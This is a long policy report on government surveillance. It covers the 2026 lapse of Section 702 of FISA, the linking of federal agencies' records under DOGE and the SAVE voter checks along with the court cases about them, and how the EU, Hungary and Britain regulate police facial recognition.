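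Reformers can deal with many such cases through exceptions. The amendment that tied in 2024 allowed searches without a warrant in emergencies or with the person's consent, so the FBI could ask the company for permission. These exceptions don't help much when a foreign spy is befriending an American official who may be cooperating. The official isn't in immediate danger, the FBI can't show probable cause, and asking for consent could ruin the investigation. A warrant rule would sometimes prevent useful searches like this one, and reformers have to argue that the protection is worth losing them.

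Supporters also point out that Section 702 contributed to 60% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, a figure that Lawfare attributes to the NSA. This is good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, which a warrant rule would still allow, but it doesn't show how often agents need to search those messages for information about Americans.

The best evidence for the agencies is that searches for Americans fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures. Many of the earlier violations came from misunderstood rules and from databases that included Section 702 material by default, which the bureau could fix without a judge. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in March 2026 that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since the 2024 changes.

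But the number of searches rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called a slight increase. In a June letter to colleagues, Senator Wyden (2026), an Oregon Democrat, wrote that searches in the category that includes American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025. That increase could have an innocent explanation, such as more foreign threats against politicians, but Wyden said the FBI had refused to give one.

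The totals may also be incomplete. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, argues that abuses involving some of the FBI's search tools probably go undetected and unreported. Outside scrutiny has also weakened, because the oversight board that examined Snowden's disclosures lost most of its members in January 2025. CyberScoop (2026) reports that supporters and critics of the programme disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

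A warrant rule could also fail to cover some searches that AI makes possible. The existing limits and the proposed rule both apply when an agent searches for a particular American. But an agency could have a language model search the collected messages for people with a certain trait or opinion, without anyone entering a name. Congress would probably need to define a search more broadly to cover this.

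### How the law lapsed in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congressional leaders struggled to agree on a long renewal, so they extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written reasons for searches about Americans, according to ABC News (2026). The text published by congress.wiki (2026) would also have required FBI lawyers to approve such searches. But the bill did not require a warrant. House leaders had also attached an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, which some conservatives had demanded.

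The Senate wouldn't take up that bill. On 30 April it approved another short extension instead, and the House agreed by 261 votes to 111, The Washington Times (2026) reported. This gave Congress until 12 June.

Himes had meanwhile proposed a compromise amendment (Office of Rep. Jim Himes, 2026). FBI agents could still have searched the database for information about an American and quickly learned whether it held anything, but they would have needed a court order to read the results, except in some urgent cases.

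Trump then made renewal much harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was known for accusing Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 didn't want Pulte to have access to it, and Himes compared the prospect to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old".

Early on 5 June, a renewal bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate. Seven Republicans, including Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Josh Hawley, voted with the Democrats (Knox, *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*, 2026). Republicans who broke with their party wanted changes to the law (Roll Call, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*, 2026).

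The House rejected a short extension of Section 702 on 11 June by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The House then left for a recess, and Section 702 expired at the end of the following day.

The left and right voted together again in these votes, but many of the Democrats had not become committed reformers. Their leaders asked for significant reforms in *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin* (Jeffries, Clark and colleagues, 2026). But Himes, who also signed it, told CT Mirror that if Trump withdrew Pulte, "I think we could be done". He was objecting to one official, whereas a warrant rule would restrain every future holder of the office, including those he trusted.

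Trump soon made a deal even less likely. After the lapse, he said he wouldn't sign a renewal unless Congress also passed a bill requiring voters to prove their citizenship, according to Fox News' *Dem senators line up behind FISA renewal despite differing concerns* (2026).

### Why the collection continues

The surveillance court had approved new certifications on 17 March 2026, three months before the lapse. Under the 2008 law that created Section 702, any order, authorisation or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date. Agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The court still supervises the programme and can punish companies that refuse to help. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Michigan Public (2026) that companies risk fines of $250,000 a day.

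Before the lapse, Himes said that no court had ever tested this arrangement. That was true only in a narrow sense, because a court had tested similar wording. In 2008, after the predecessor to Section 702 expired, Yahoo refused to obey a directive. The surveillance court ruled that the wording kept the directive in force and ordered Yahoo to comply, as the Brennan Center pointed out. Congress later strengthened the wording. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that companies would lose their legal protection and stop cooperating. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the transition rules explicitly preserve that protection for existing directives.

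Some doubt remains about companies that had not received a directive by 12 June, because the clause refers to directives already issued. The lapse has not blinded the agencies, although the programme's supporters had warned for years that it would. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to take any risk that Congress could have avoided.

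### The race to renew before January

In the November midterm elections, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate from January 2027. This made some Democratic supporters of Section 702 more eager to renew it while Republicans were still in charge. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, were pressing for a renewal before January. Himes warned that a renewal early in 2027 would produce "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026).

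Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress did this in December 2023, when it extended Section 702 by four months on page 2,353 of a defence bill, as Singh reported for Reuters. Members who oppose the surveillance then can't vote against it without voting against the whole defence budget.

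On 12 November, 27 groups led by the progressive organisation Demand Progress, including the ACLU and the Brennan Center, asked congressional leaders not to use the defence bill in this way. Some AI-safety groups have also signed letters on Section 702. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), an adviser to the group cited the outcry over Flock cameras as evidence that Americans don't want mass surveillance. Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute, a criminal-justice reform group, objected to renewing the law, at a time of growing concern about presidential power, without a warrant rule or a ban on buying data.

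The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA have urged Congress to restore the law, warning that delay endangers troops abroad and people at home. As of 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed the renewal as an open question. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

Reformers will have more votes in January. The certifications expire on 17 March, and that deadline will put pressure on the agencies' supporters, much as the approaching end of Section 215 did in 2015. Without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the person was a foreign power or its agent. At the 2025 number of targets, that would mean almost 1,400 applications every working day, and many of the targets probably wouldn't qualify.

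The deadline carries a risk for reformers too. Six days before the lapse, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order might face a court challenge, but if it survived, the president could set and change the rules for searching Americans' messages without asking Congress.

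## What changed when the US government joined up its databases?

Americans give the government a lot of information about themselves on tax returns, benefit claims and voter registration forms, so agencies can learn much about them without Section 702 or a data broker. For half a century, federal law mostly kept those records with the agencies that collected them. In 2025 the Trump administration began linking the records. Judges have ruled against four of the resulting projects, but the Supreme Court has twice let officials keep using the data during an appeal.

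### Why agencies kept their records apart

Proposals in the 1960s called for a federal data centre that would combine different agencies' records on each person, probably under their Social Security number. The public was outraged, and critical hearings in Congress nearly ended the proposals, according to Judge Sparkle Sooknanan's opinion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Congress then passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which was meant to make it "legally impossible" for the government to build an Orwellian dossier on a citizen.

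Under the act, an agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's consent, unless an exception applies. One exception lets the agency's own employees see a record if they need it for their work. Another allows any "routine use" compatible with the reason the agency collected the record. For example, a benefits office can usually send a claimant's bank details to the Treasury so that the Treasury can pay the claim.

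Agencies must also keep their records accurate enough to be fair, protect them, and let people see and correct them. Before an agency creates a new system of records or uses an old one in a new way, it must publish a notice explaining whom the system covers, who will use it, and for what purpose. The public then has at least 30 days to comment.

In 1988 Congress added rules to the Privacy Act for computer matching, the automated comparison of one agency's records with another's. Agencies now need a written agreement before matching records. Congress also stated that nothing in the 1988 law authorised a national data bank, but it did not ban one, so another law could still authorise it. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. Separate laws make tax returns and Social Security records confidential.

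### One person in four databases

Suppose Elena was born in Honduras, became an American citizen in 2019 and works as a carer in Houston. Her tax return gives her employer, income and address, and lists her brother as a dependant. A disability claim she once made includes her psychiatric history. Her immigration file names the relatives who came with her, including her brother, whose visa has expired. Election records show when she voted and which party's primary she chose.

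Each office has an ordinary reason to keep its record. Someone who links the four records learns where a man without a visa probably lives. The same person learns that a woman who votes in the opposition's primaries has a brother the government could deport and a medical history she would hate to see published. Officials could also search for everyone in Texas with those traits.

Linking records also spreads mistakes. Elena got her Social Security number before she became a citizen, so the Social Security Administration may still list her as a noncitizen. That error would do little harm until election officials relied on the same record, and then she could be wrongly prevented from voting.

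### The orders of 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, and told agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records. In March he signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025), against "information silos". It required agency heads to open all unclassified records to officials chosen by the president or by the agency heads themselves, so that those officials could find waste, fraud and abuse. It also required agency heads to let agencies share and consolidate those records.

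Both orders required agencies to stay within the law, so neither overrode the Privacy Act. But many of the barriers between agencies were internal rules, and Trump gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or modify any guidance that hindered data sharing. He also demanded "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data stored by third parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced in December, would write the order into law.

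DOGE's access to the Social Security Administration was especially sensitive because the agency holds bank-account numbers, addresses and, for people who claim disability benefits, detailed medical histories. A former acting chief of staff at the agency said that fraud reviewers normally start with anonymised data and see names only in files that look suspicious. DOGE got far broader access. It also gained access to the systems of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants.

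The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adopted a policy that let it share thousands of taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities, as Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. Immigrants without legal status often pay tax, partly because they have been able to rely on the IRS to keep their details confidential.

### How SAVE checks a voter list

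The best-documented case of linked databases is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). Congress created it in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. A caseworker generally entered one applicant's immigration number, and the system searched the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS's) own files. It couldn't search by Social Security number or process a list of people, and it ordinarily couldn't confirm that someone born in the United States was a citizen.

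DHS removed all three limits in May 2025, after Trump ordered the department to help states check voters' citizenship. The appeals court order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes how the new version works. A state uploads its voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS passes them to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own records and reports whether each detail matches and whether its records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of a matching Social Security number, DHS receives the whole number for its own records. The state then gets either confirmation that the voter is a citizen or an instruction to find out more.

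By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to a government filing that NPR cited in *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Many of them may be noncitizens, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. If that share held everywhere, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 7,000 citizens. One county is a poor basis for a national estimate, though, and the quarter includes only people whose proof was already on file.

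Sooknanan found that states had cancelled the registrations of some of the plaintiffs' members after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens.

### How much of this was AI?

The court papers on SAVE describe software that compares names, dates and numbers and returns a yes or a no. Agencies could already do that when Congress regulated computer matching in 1988, so a ban on AI surveillance would not have affected SAVE. Executive Order 14243 doesn't mention AI, although critics often call the new federal databases "AI-driven".

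Other claims concern plans or allegations. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement hired the data-analysis company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking who has left. The software may differ from what the agency contracted for, and Palantir denies building a master database of Americans. Charles Borges, then Social Security's chief data officer, alleged in an August 2025 whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had copied the agency's master file to a cloud server without proper security oversight. The agency said the data was secure. His complaint was about who could access the file, and it would be as serious even if nobody ever ran AI on it.

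AI would matter more for records that language models can read but simple matching can't use, such as psychiatric notes or the free text of an asylum interview. EFF's testimony to Congress in June 2026 spoke only of AI's "potential" to increase the government's capacity to track people, and took its examples of existing use from China and from American police forces' real-time crime centres. Among federal systems, the face-scanning app Mobile Fortify is a much clearer case of AI in use on the public than any of the four data projects that judges have examined.

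### What the courts decided

| Records | Who sued | Main ruling | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | Two unions and a grassroots advocacy group | Supreme Court allowed DOGE access, June 2025 | Trial judge is letting the plaintiffs investigate alleged breaches of her orders |
| Federal personnel (OPM) | Unions | Disclosure to DOGE was unlawful, October 2026 | Judge has yet to decide the remedy |
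| Taxpayers' addresses | A coalition of groups | Sharing was probably unlawful, September 2026 | Appeals court upheld the block |
| SAVE | League of Women Voters, EPIC and individual citizens | Unlawful, June 2026 | Supreme Court revived it during the appeal |

In April 2025 the judge in the Social Security case limited what DOGE could see. Its staff could still use anonymised data, and could get particular people's records if they explained in writing why they needed them. The appeals court refused by nine votes to six to suspend those limits, but the Supreme Court suspended them on 6 June, in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). The majority listed the legal factors it had to consider and said they favoured the government, but did not explain why, so the order did not settle whether DOGE's access was lawful. According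 to AFSCME, one of the unions in the case, the order also suspended a requirement that DOGE delete the personal data it already had.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, objecting that the government had not shown that waiting would cause harm. Later events make her objection look stronger. Plaintiffs alleged that DOGE had ignored the trial judge's orders to stop using the data, and the judge refused to cancel an investigation into the claim, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

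The personnel case reached a final ruling on the law on 20 October 2026, when Judge Denise Cote held that OPM had violated the Privacy Act twice, by disclosing the records to DOGE and by failing to protect their security (Mario Trujillo, EFF, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, 2026). By then, 21 months after the disclosures began, many of the DOGE staff had left government and OPM had withdrawn their access. The government argues that no further relief is needed (The Dispute Index, *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules*, 2026). The plaintiffs want DOGE staff to delete any copies they still have (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026). A court can order that, but it can't easily check that nobody kept a copy. Federal employees may also get another remedy through a proposed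 class action, which a judge in Washington has allowed to proceed (Law360, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*).

The challengers' clearest success so far involves tax records. In September 2026 three appeals judges unanimously upheld a November 2025 decision that stopped the IRS from sharing addresses with immigration authorities (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). They held that the arrangement probably violates the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

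Sooknanan ruled in June 2026 that the enlarged SAVE system violated both the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and shut it down. An appeals panel voted two to one against reviving it, but the Supreme Court revived it on 25 September by six votes to three, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

This time, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority gave reasons. It relied on a 1996 immigration law, which begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law" and bars any government entity or official from restricting another from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The majority thought this probably overrides the Privacy Act, arguing that otherwise an official holding such information would have to break one law or the other. Jackson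 replied that the 1996 law stops officials from imposing restrictions, whereas here Congress itself had imposed them. The majority called that distinction "illusory" because officials have to invoke a law to enforce it.

If the majority's view prevails, the Privacy Act will do little to stop any agency from giving DHS citizenship data. The reasoning doesn't obviously extend to medical histories, bank details or tax records, because the 1996 law covers only citizenship and immigration status. The judgement was preliminary, and the appeal continues.

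The government is also pursuing a larger project, a list of the adult citizens in every state. Democrats alleged in September that DHS had kept working on the lists without providing court-ordered updates (Hutzler, *DHS ignored court by continuing work on voter citizenship lists without notice*). In October, *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (News From The States, 2026) reported that a related effort to send states' voter data to DHS had mostly failed, and that a federal judge had declared it illegal. But a court filing suggests that work on the citizenship lists is continuing (Knutson, *Trump administration still pursuing federal voter lists for 2028 election*, 2026).

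### Fraud and efficiency

The government has a reasonable case for comparing records. If someone claims unemployment pay in both Ohio and Texas, each state may miss the fraud unless they compare records. Matching benefit rolls with death records can stop payments to people who have died. The stated aims of Executive Order 14243 included reducing duplication and catching overpayments, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) added that access to state data would improve oversight of programmes that federal taxpayers help fund. On voting, DHS's general counsel, James Percival, complained that the left was fighting to "stop us from solving problems they insist do not exist" (NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026)).

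None of this explains why reviewers need everybody's names and medical records from the start. Agencies have been able to use matching agreements since 1988, and Social Security's own reviewers were already finding fraud with anonymised data. The judge in that case repeatedly asked why DOGE needed more, and found the government's answers "imprecise, contradictory, and insufficient". Cote reached a similar conclusion about OPM, writing that the record "provides no support" for the claim that OPM opened its systems so quickly because of a modernisation plan. The watchdog group POGO argues that the order against silos conflicts with good data-security practice and serves the administration's deportation goals.

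The government told the Supreme Court that the limits on DOGE were inefficient and amounted to "micromanaging". The limits would certainly have slowed DOGE's staff down. Whether that delay was acceptable depends on how much fraud the staff would have missed, and the government offered the courts very little evidence of any.

### What EFF asked Congress for

On 4 June 2026, EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia gave evidence to a House subcommittee studying AI and cybersecurity. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), he opposed any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance. His example was a language model that uses somebody's web visits, social media activity and phone location during services to infer which mosque they attend. He also warned that officials would rubber-stamp an AI system's conclusions and secrecy would hide its mistakes.

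He asked Congress to immediately close the data broker loophole, by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, and to reform Section 702. He also wanted judges to oversee surveillance more closely, members of Congress to get more information about what the administration is doing, and a law to govern classification, which presidents now largely control. He argued that agencies should disclose the software flaws they discover instead of saving them for spying.

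These proposals would reduce what agencies collect but do little about records agencies already hold. Neither bill would have kept DOGE out of OPM's files or stopped DHS from linking SAVE to Social Security. To prevent that, Congress would probably have to narrow the 1996 immigration law, tighten the Privacy Act's exception for employees who "need" a record, and give courts a faster way to protect data before anyone copies it. Guariglia may have left out these changes because the subject was AI security rather than the Privacy Act.

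He also asked Congress not to make AI companies get the government's permission before they release a model. EFF sees this request as consistent with the others because they all limit what the executive branch can control. Many AI-safety groups want the government to have the power to require this permission for the most capable models.

### What an autocrat could do with linked records

In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of people connected to the opposing presidential campaign and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing. Nixon needed Walters because the IRS held the tax records. An aide with direct access to a linked database could have searched those records without asking him.

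That is the main reason linked records worry people who study power concentration. Forethought's account of coups starts with the officials and soldiers who can refuse an order, and OPM's files describe millions of those officials. Combined with tax and medical records, those files could show which officials are in debt, have a sick child or have something to hide. Forethought also fears that a leader could enforce neglected laws only against opponents. The leader would need to know which opponents have broken which laws, and linked records can show that. A national list of citizens could help a ruler decide who votes.

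The fact that an autocrat could use linked databases isn't evidence that the government linking them is autocratic, though. Every modern state holds records that an autocrat would want, and Denmark and Estonia link theirs far more thoroughly than the United States does.

Better evidence would come from how officials use the data. Investigators could check search logs for queries about donors, protesters or party members that had nothing to do with fraud. They could also compare enforcement rates. If the IRS audited 1% of restaurant owners but 8% of otherwise similar owners who had given money to the opposition, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Investigators could also check whether data went to campaign staff or outside political groups.

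One court filing comes close to that last kind of evidence. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court in the Social Security case that a member of the agency's DOGE team had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The department said it had seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data. The filing shows that someone with access was willing to make such a deal, but not that senior officials knew about it.

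SAVE's wrongful flagging of voters is weaker evidence of a power grab, because outdated records can explain the errors without any plan to keep opponents from voting. Sooknanan found that the agencies knew their citizenship data was unreliable, but she also described them as scrambling to carry out the president's order, so haste is another plausible explanation.

Outsiders may struggle to get the evidence to settle such questions. The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep an account of most disclosures to other bodies, but not of disclosures to their own employees who need the records for their work. If an agency puts a political appointee on its staff, as agencies did with many members of DOGE, it can argue that it doesn't have to log what that person looks at.

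## Can countries agree to ban biometric mass surveillance?

A face can serve as the shared identity number that Americans feared in the 1960s, because a government can use it to link camera footage to the files it already holds. Since 2021, campaigners, regulators and UN officials have asked states to give up this ability in public places. The EU has gone furthest. Its binding ban has applied since February 2025, but it covers only live identification by police and has several exceptions.

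### What each kind of rule asks of a state

A ban requires a state to give up a tool permanently, even where it would help. A moratorium requires the state to stop using it until the state has met certain conditions, so the police have to show that the tool is safe before they can use it again. A rule with exceptions lets police keep the equipment and use it in situations listed in the law.

A ban can slow a would-be autocrat, but a rule with exceptions leaves a working surveillance system in place, which a new ruler can expand with only compliant judges or a new law. A moratorium may not last long enough to make a difference. Virginia's 2021 law on police facial recognition worked much like a moratorium, and the legislature ended it the following year.

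### The calls of 2021

Campaigners made the broadest demand in June 2021, in an open letter drafted by Access Now, Amnesty International, EDRi, Human Rights Watch and two other groups. They wanted to bar governments and companies from using remote biometric recognition in publicly accessible places, because "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat". They also called for an end to public investment in facial recognition and for reparations to people the technology had harmed, according to EPIC (2021), which signed the letter. Amnesty International (2021) said the letter was meant to help groups move from demanding a moratorium to demanding a ban. The signatories listed on Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance* range from Brazilian consumer lawyers to a European trade union, but don't include the Future of Life Institute.

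Three official bodies made related calls in the same year.

| Call | What it asked for | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-society letter, June | Ban on remote biometric recognition in public places, by governments and companies | Never |
| EU data protection authorities, June | General ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voice and other human features in public places, in any context | Never |
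| UN human rights chief, September | Moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places | When authorities can show that it respects privacy and has no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination |
| UNESCO, November | No use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | No end date, but not binding |

The EU authorities' joint opinion was notable because it came from regulators who enforce privacy law, but it was only advice. UN human rights chief Michelle Bachelet's proposal becomes weaker as software improves. Britain's Home Office already describes one new face-matching algorithm as highly accurate and free of bias, so a government could argue that it had met two of her conditions while using the software to watch its critics.

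UNESCO's recommendation has the widest support but is also the weakest. All 193 member states adopted it, including China and Russia. It doesn't define mass surveillance, and no court can enforce it, so a government can endorse it and claim that it uses its own cameras only to find criminals. Moscow's police still used the facial recognition system Sfera to find and detain protesters.

European groups also tried to get a ban through public pressure. Their Reclaim Your Face campaign launched a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if a million people sign it, but it fell far short of that number. Politicians were more receptive, and by April 2021, 116 members of the European Parliament had written a letter demanding action, according to Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021).

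### How the EU's ban acquired exceptions

The Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that same month. Its draft restricted live identification by police but allowed exceptions. In a joint statement published by Statewatch, 115 organisations asked lawmakers to remove the exceptions and extend the ban to companies and recorded footage.

In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a full ban on live biometric surveillance, but it dropped the ban that December in a three-day negotiation with national governments (Biometric Update, *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*). The governments wanted exceptions for their police. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of Parliament, called the result an "attack on civil rights" (quoted in Biometric Update, *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*).

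Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks the final rule into four tests, and the ban applies only to a system that meets all of them:

- It identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database.
- It works live or without significant delay.
- It operates in a place open to the public, which can include private property such as a shop or stadium.
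- Police, or someone acting for them, use it for law enforcement.

A supermarket that scans for shoplifters on its own account is therefore outside the ban, though other rules apply to it.

Police may still use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to search for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

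These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law adopting them. The police force must then assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, within limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start scanning first but must request approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

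The Act regulates searches of recorded footage as high-risk instead of banning them. Police need approval to search recordings for a particular suspect, but they can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start, and the crime doesn't have to be serious. They don't need approval when they first identify a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027. In the meantime, the main limit is an older data-protection law for police, which allows biometric identification only where it is strictly necessary.

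Treating the two differently has some justification, because live identification lets officers pick someone out of a crowd and stop them on the spot, while a search of recordings leaves time for a judge to intervene. But to a protester who fears losing a government job, it matters little whether officials learn her name that afternoon or the next morning. The 115 organisations also called recorded searches equally harmful.

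### A march and a missing child

Police in a European capital break the law if they connect live cameras to a face database to identify people at a protest march, because the system meets all four tests and no exception covers attending a protest.

The answer changes if detectives believe that a murder suspect is in the crowd. With a national law and a judge's approval, they can scan the march for that one person. With only one face on the watchlist and one error per million comparisons, the rate in the earlier stadium example, police could expect one false alert in every 50 marches of this size. But the cameras still have to scan every marcher's face, and the marchers can't check whose face is on the watchlist.

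Police who search their recordings that evening face the looser rules. They can try to identify a man who threw a brick, but they can't try to identify everyone in the crowd unless they can link those people to an offence, which is easy if the government has made it illegal to attend.

When a six-year-old disappears from a railway station, the law allows much more. If the country has adopted the missing-person exception, officers can load the child's photograph and scan the station's live cameras immediately, then ask for approval within 24 hours. If a judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Police can also register late in urgent cases, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, but they can't lawfully start scanning unless they have already assessed the effect on fundamental rights. In a country that has adopted no exceptions, police generally can't scan live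 at all, though they can search the station's recordings. Some countries treat missing-person searches as administrative work, and there general data-protection law applies instead of the police ban.

A complete ban would rule out using live biometric surveillance to search for a missing child. Its supporters have to accept that loss and argue that it is justified because the same equipment could scan people at a protest march.

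### Hungary and Pride

Hungary provides the best evidence for their argument. *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), by Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, describes how the country expanded police facial recognition in stages. From 2015 the law allowed it for criminal investigations, and from 2024 for petty offences punishable by imprisonment. In March 2025 parliament extended it to every petty offence. The same package allowed police to ban assemblies that "promote" homosexuality and made attending one a petty offence, with a fine of up to €500. Covering one's face at a protest was already a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

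Police can send a face image from street cameras or their own recordings of a demonstration to a central system. The system compares it with a national register and returns the five closest matches, from which police may choose a suspect. They don't need a judge's approval, and the law doesn't limit how many people they can investigate in one proceeding.

A Commission spokesperson said that the legality of Hungary's facial recognition system under the AI Act would depend on whether it identified people live, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. In EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025), four groups argued that it did, because police have a direct connection to the system and could identify people while a protest was still going on. The Act's definition of live identification covers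 short delays, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. But whether the system was fast enough to meet that definition is a question of fact, and officials refused the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's request for basic technical information, including processing speed and accuracy.

Budapest's mayor turned the June 2025 march into a city event, and several hundred thousand people came. The authorities announced that they wouldn't pursue participants for petty offences, so the mass fines people had feared didn't follow. Police also banned a smaller march in Pécs, and when its organiser held it anyway, they questioned him as a criminal suspect and recommended charges. They hardly needed facial recognition to find the organiser, but the software would matter more for punishing people in the crowd, whose names the police don't know.

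The Commission was slow to respond. Two days before the Budapest march, EFF joined EDRi and nearly 50 other organisations in urging it to act. In September, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) called for infringement proceedings, through which the Commission can take a member state to court. Campaigners were still pressing for action in mid-October, six months after the Hungarian amendments took effect.

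After an election, Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán as prime minister in May 2026, and police let Budapest Pride go ahead the next month. Organisers counted at least 50,000 people, although the amendment meant to ban the march was still in force, according to HVG's *Itt vannak a legjobb képek* (2026). Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reports that parliament voted 139 to 51 in October to soften the law restricting depictions of homosexuality, though human-rights advocates still saw important gaps. That reform weakens the grounds for banning Pride. But a different statute extended facial recognition to all petty offences, so removing the restrictions on depictions wouldn't in itself repeal that extension. If it stays in force, a future government could use it to punish other kinds of protest.

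### Britain expands live scanning

British police don't have to follow the AI Act, because Britain has left the EU. London's Metropolitan Police ran a six-month trial of facial recognition cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, in the south of the city. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The force planned to put similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. In November it gave 100 officers handheld face scanners for a trial. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British digital-rights group, criticised the trial for scanning people without their consent.

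Some of the Croydon suspects were wanted for rape or kidnap, so the benefits are real. The police also reported that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. That figure is weaker evidence, because crime might have fallen as much without the cameras.

The High Court found the force's policy lawful in April 2026, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Thompson, a Black community worker, had been walking near London Bridge when the software matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to scan and whom to look for. The judges disagreed because the policy limits scanning to crime and missing-person hotspots,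 security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also requires officers to consider whether scanning would deter lawful protest.

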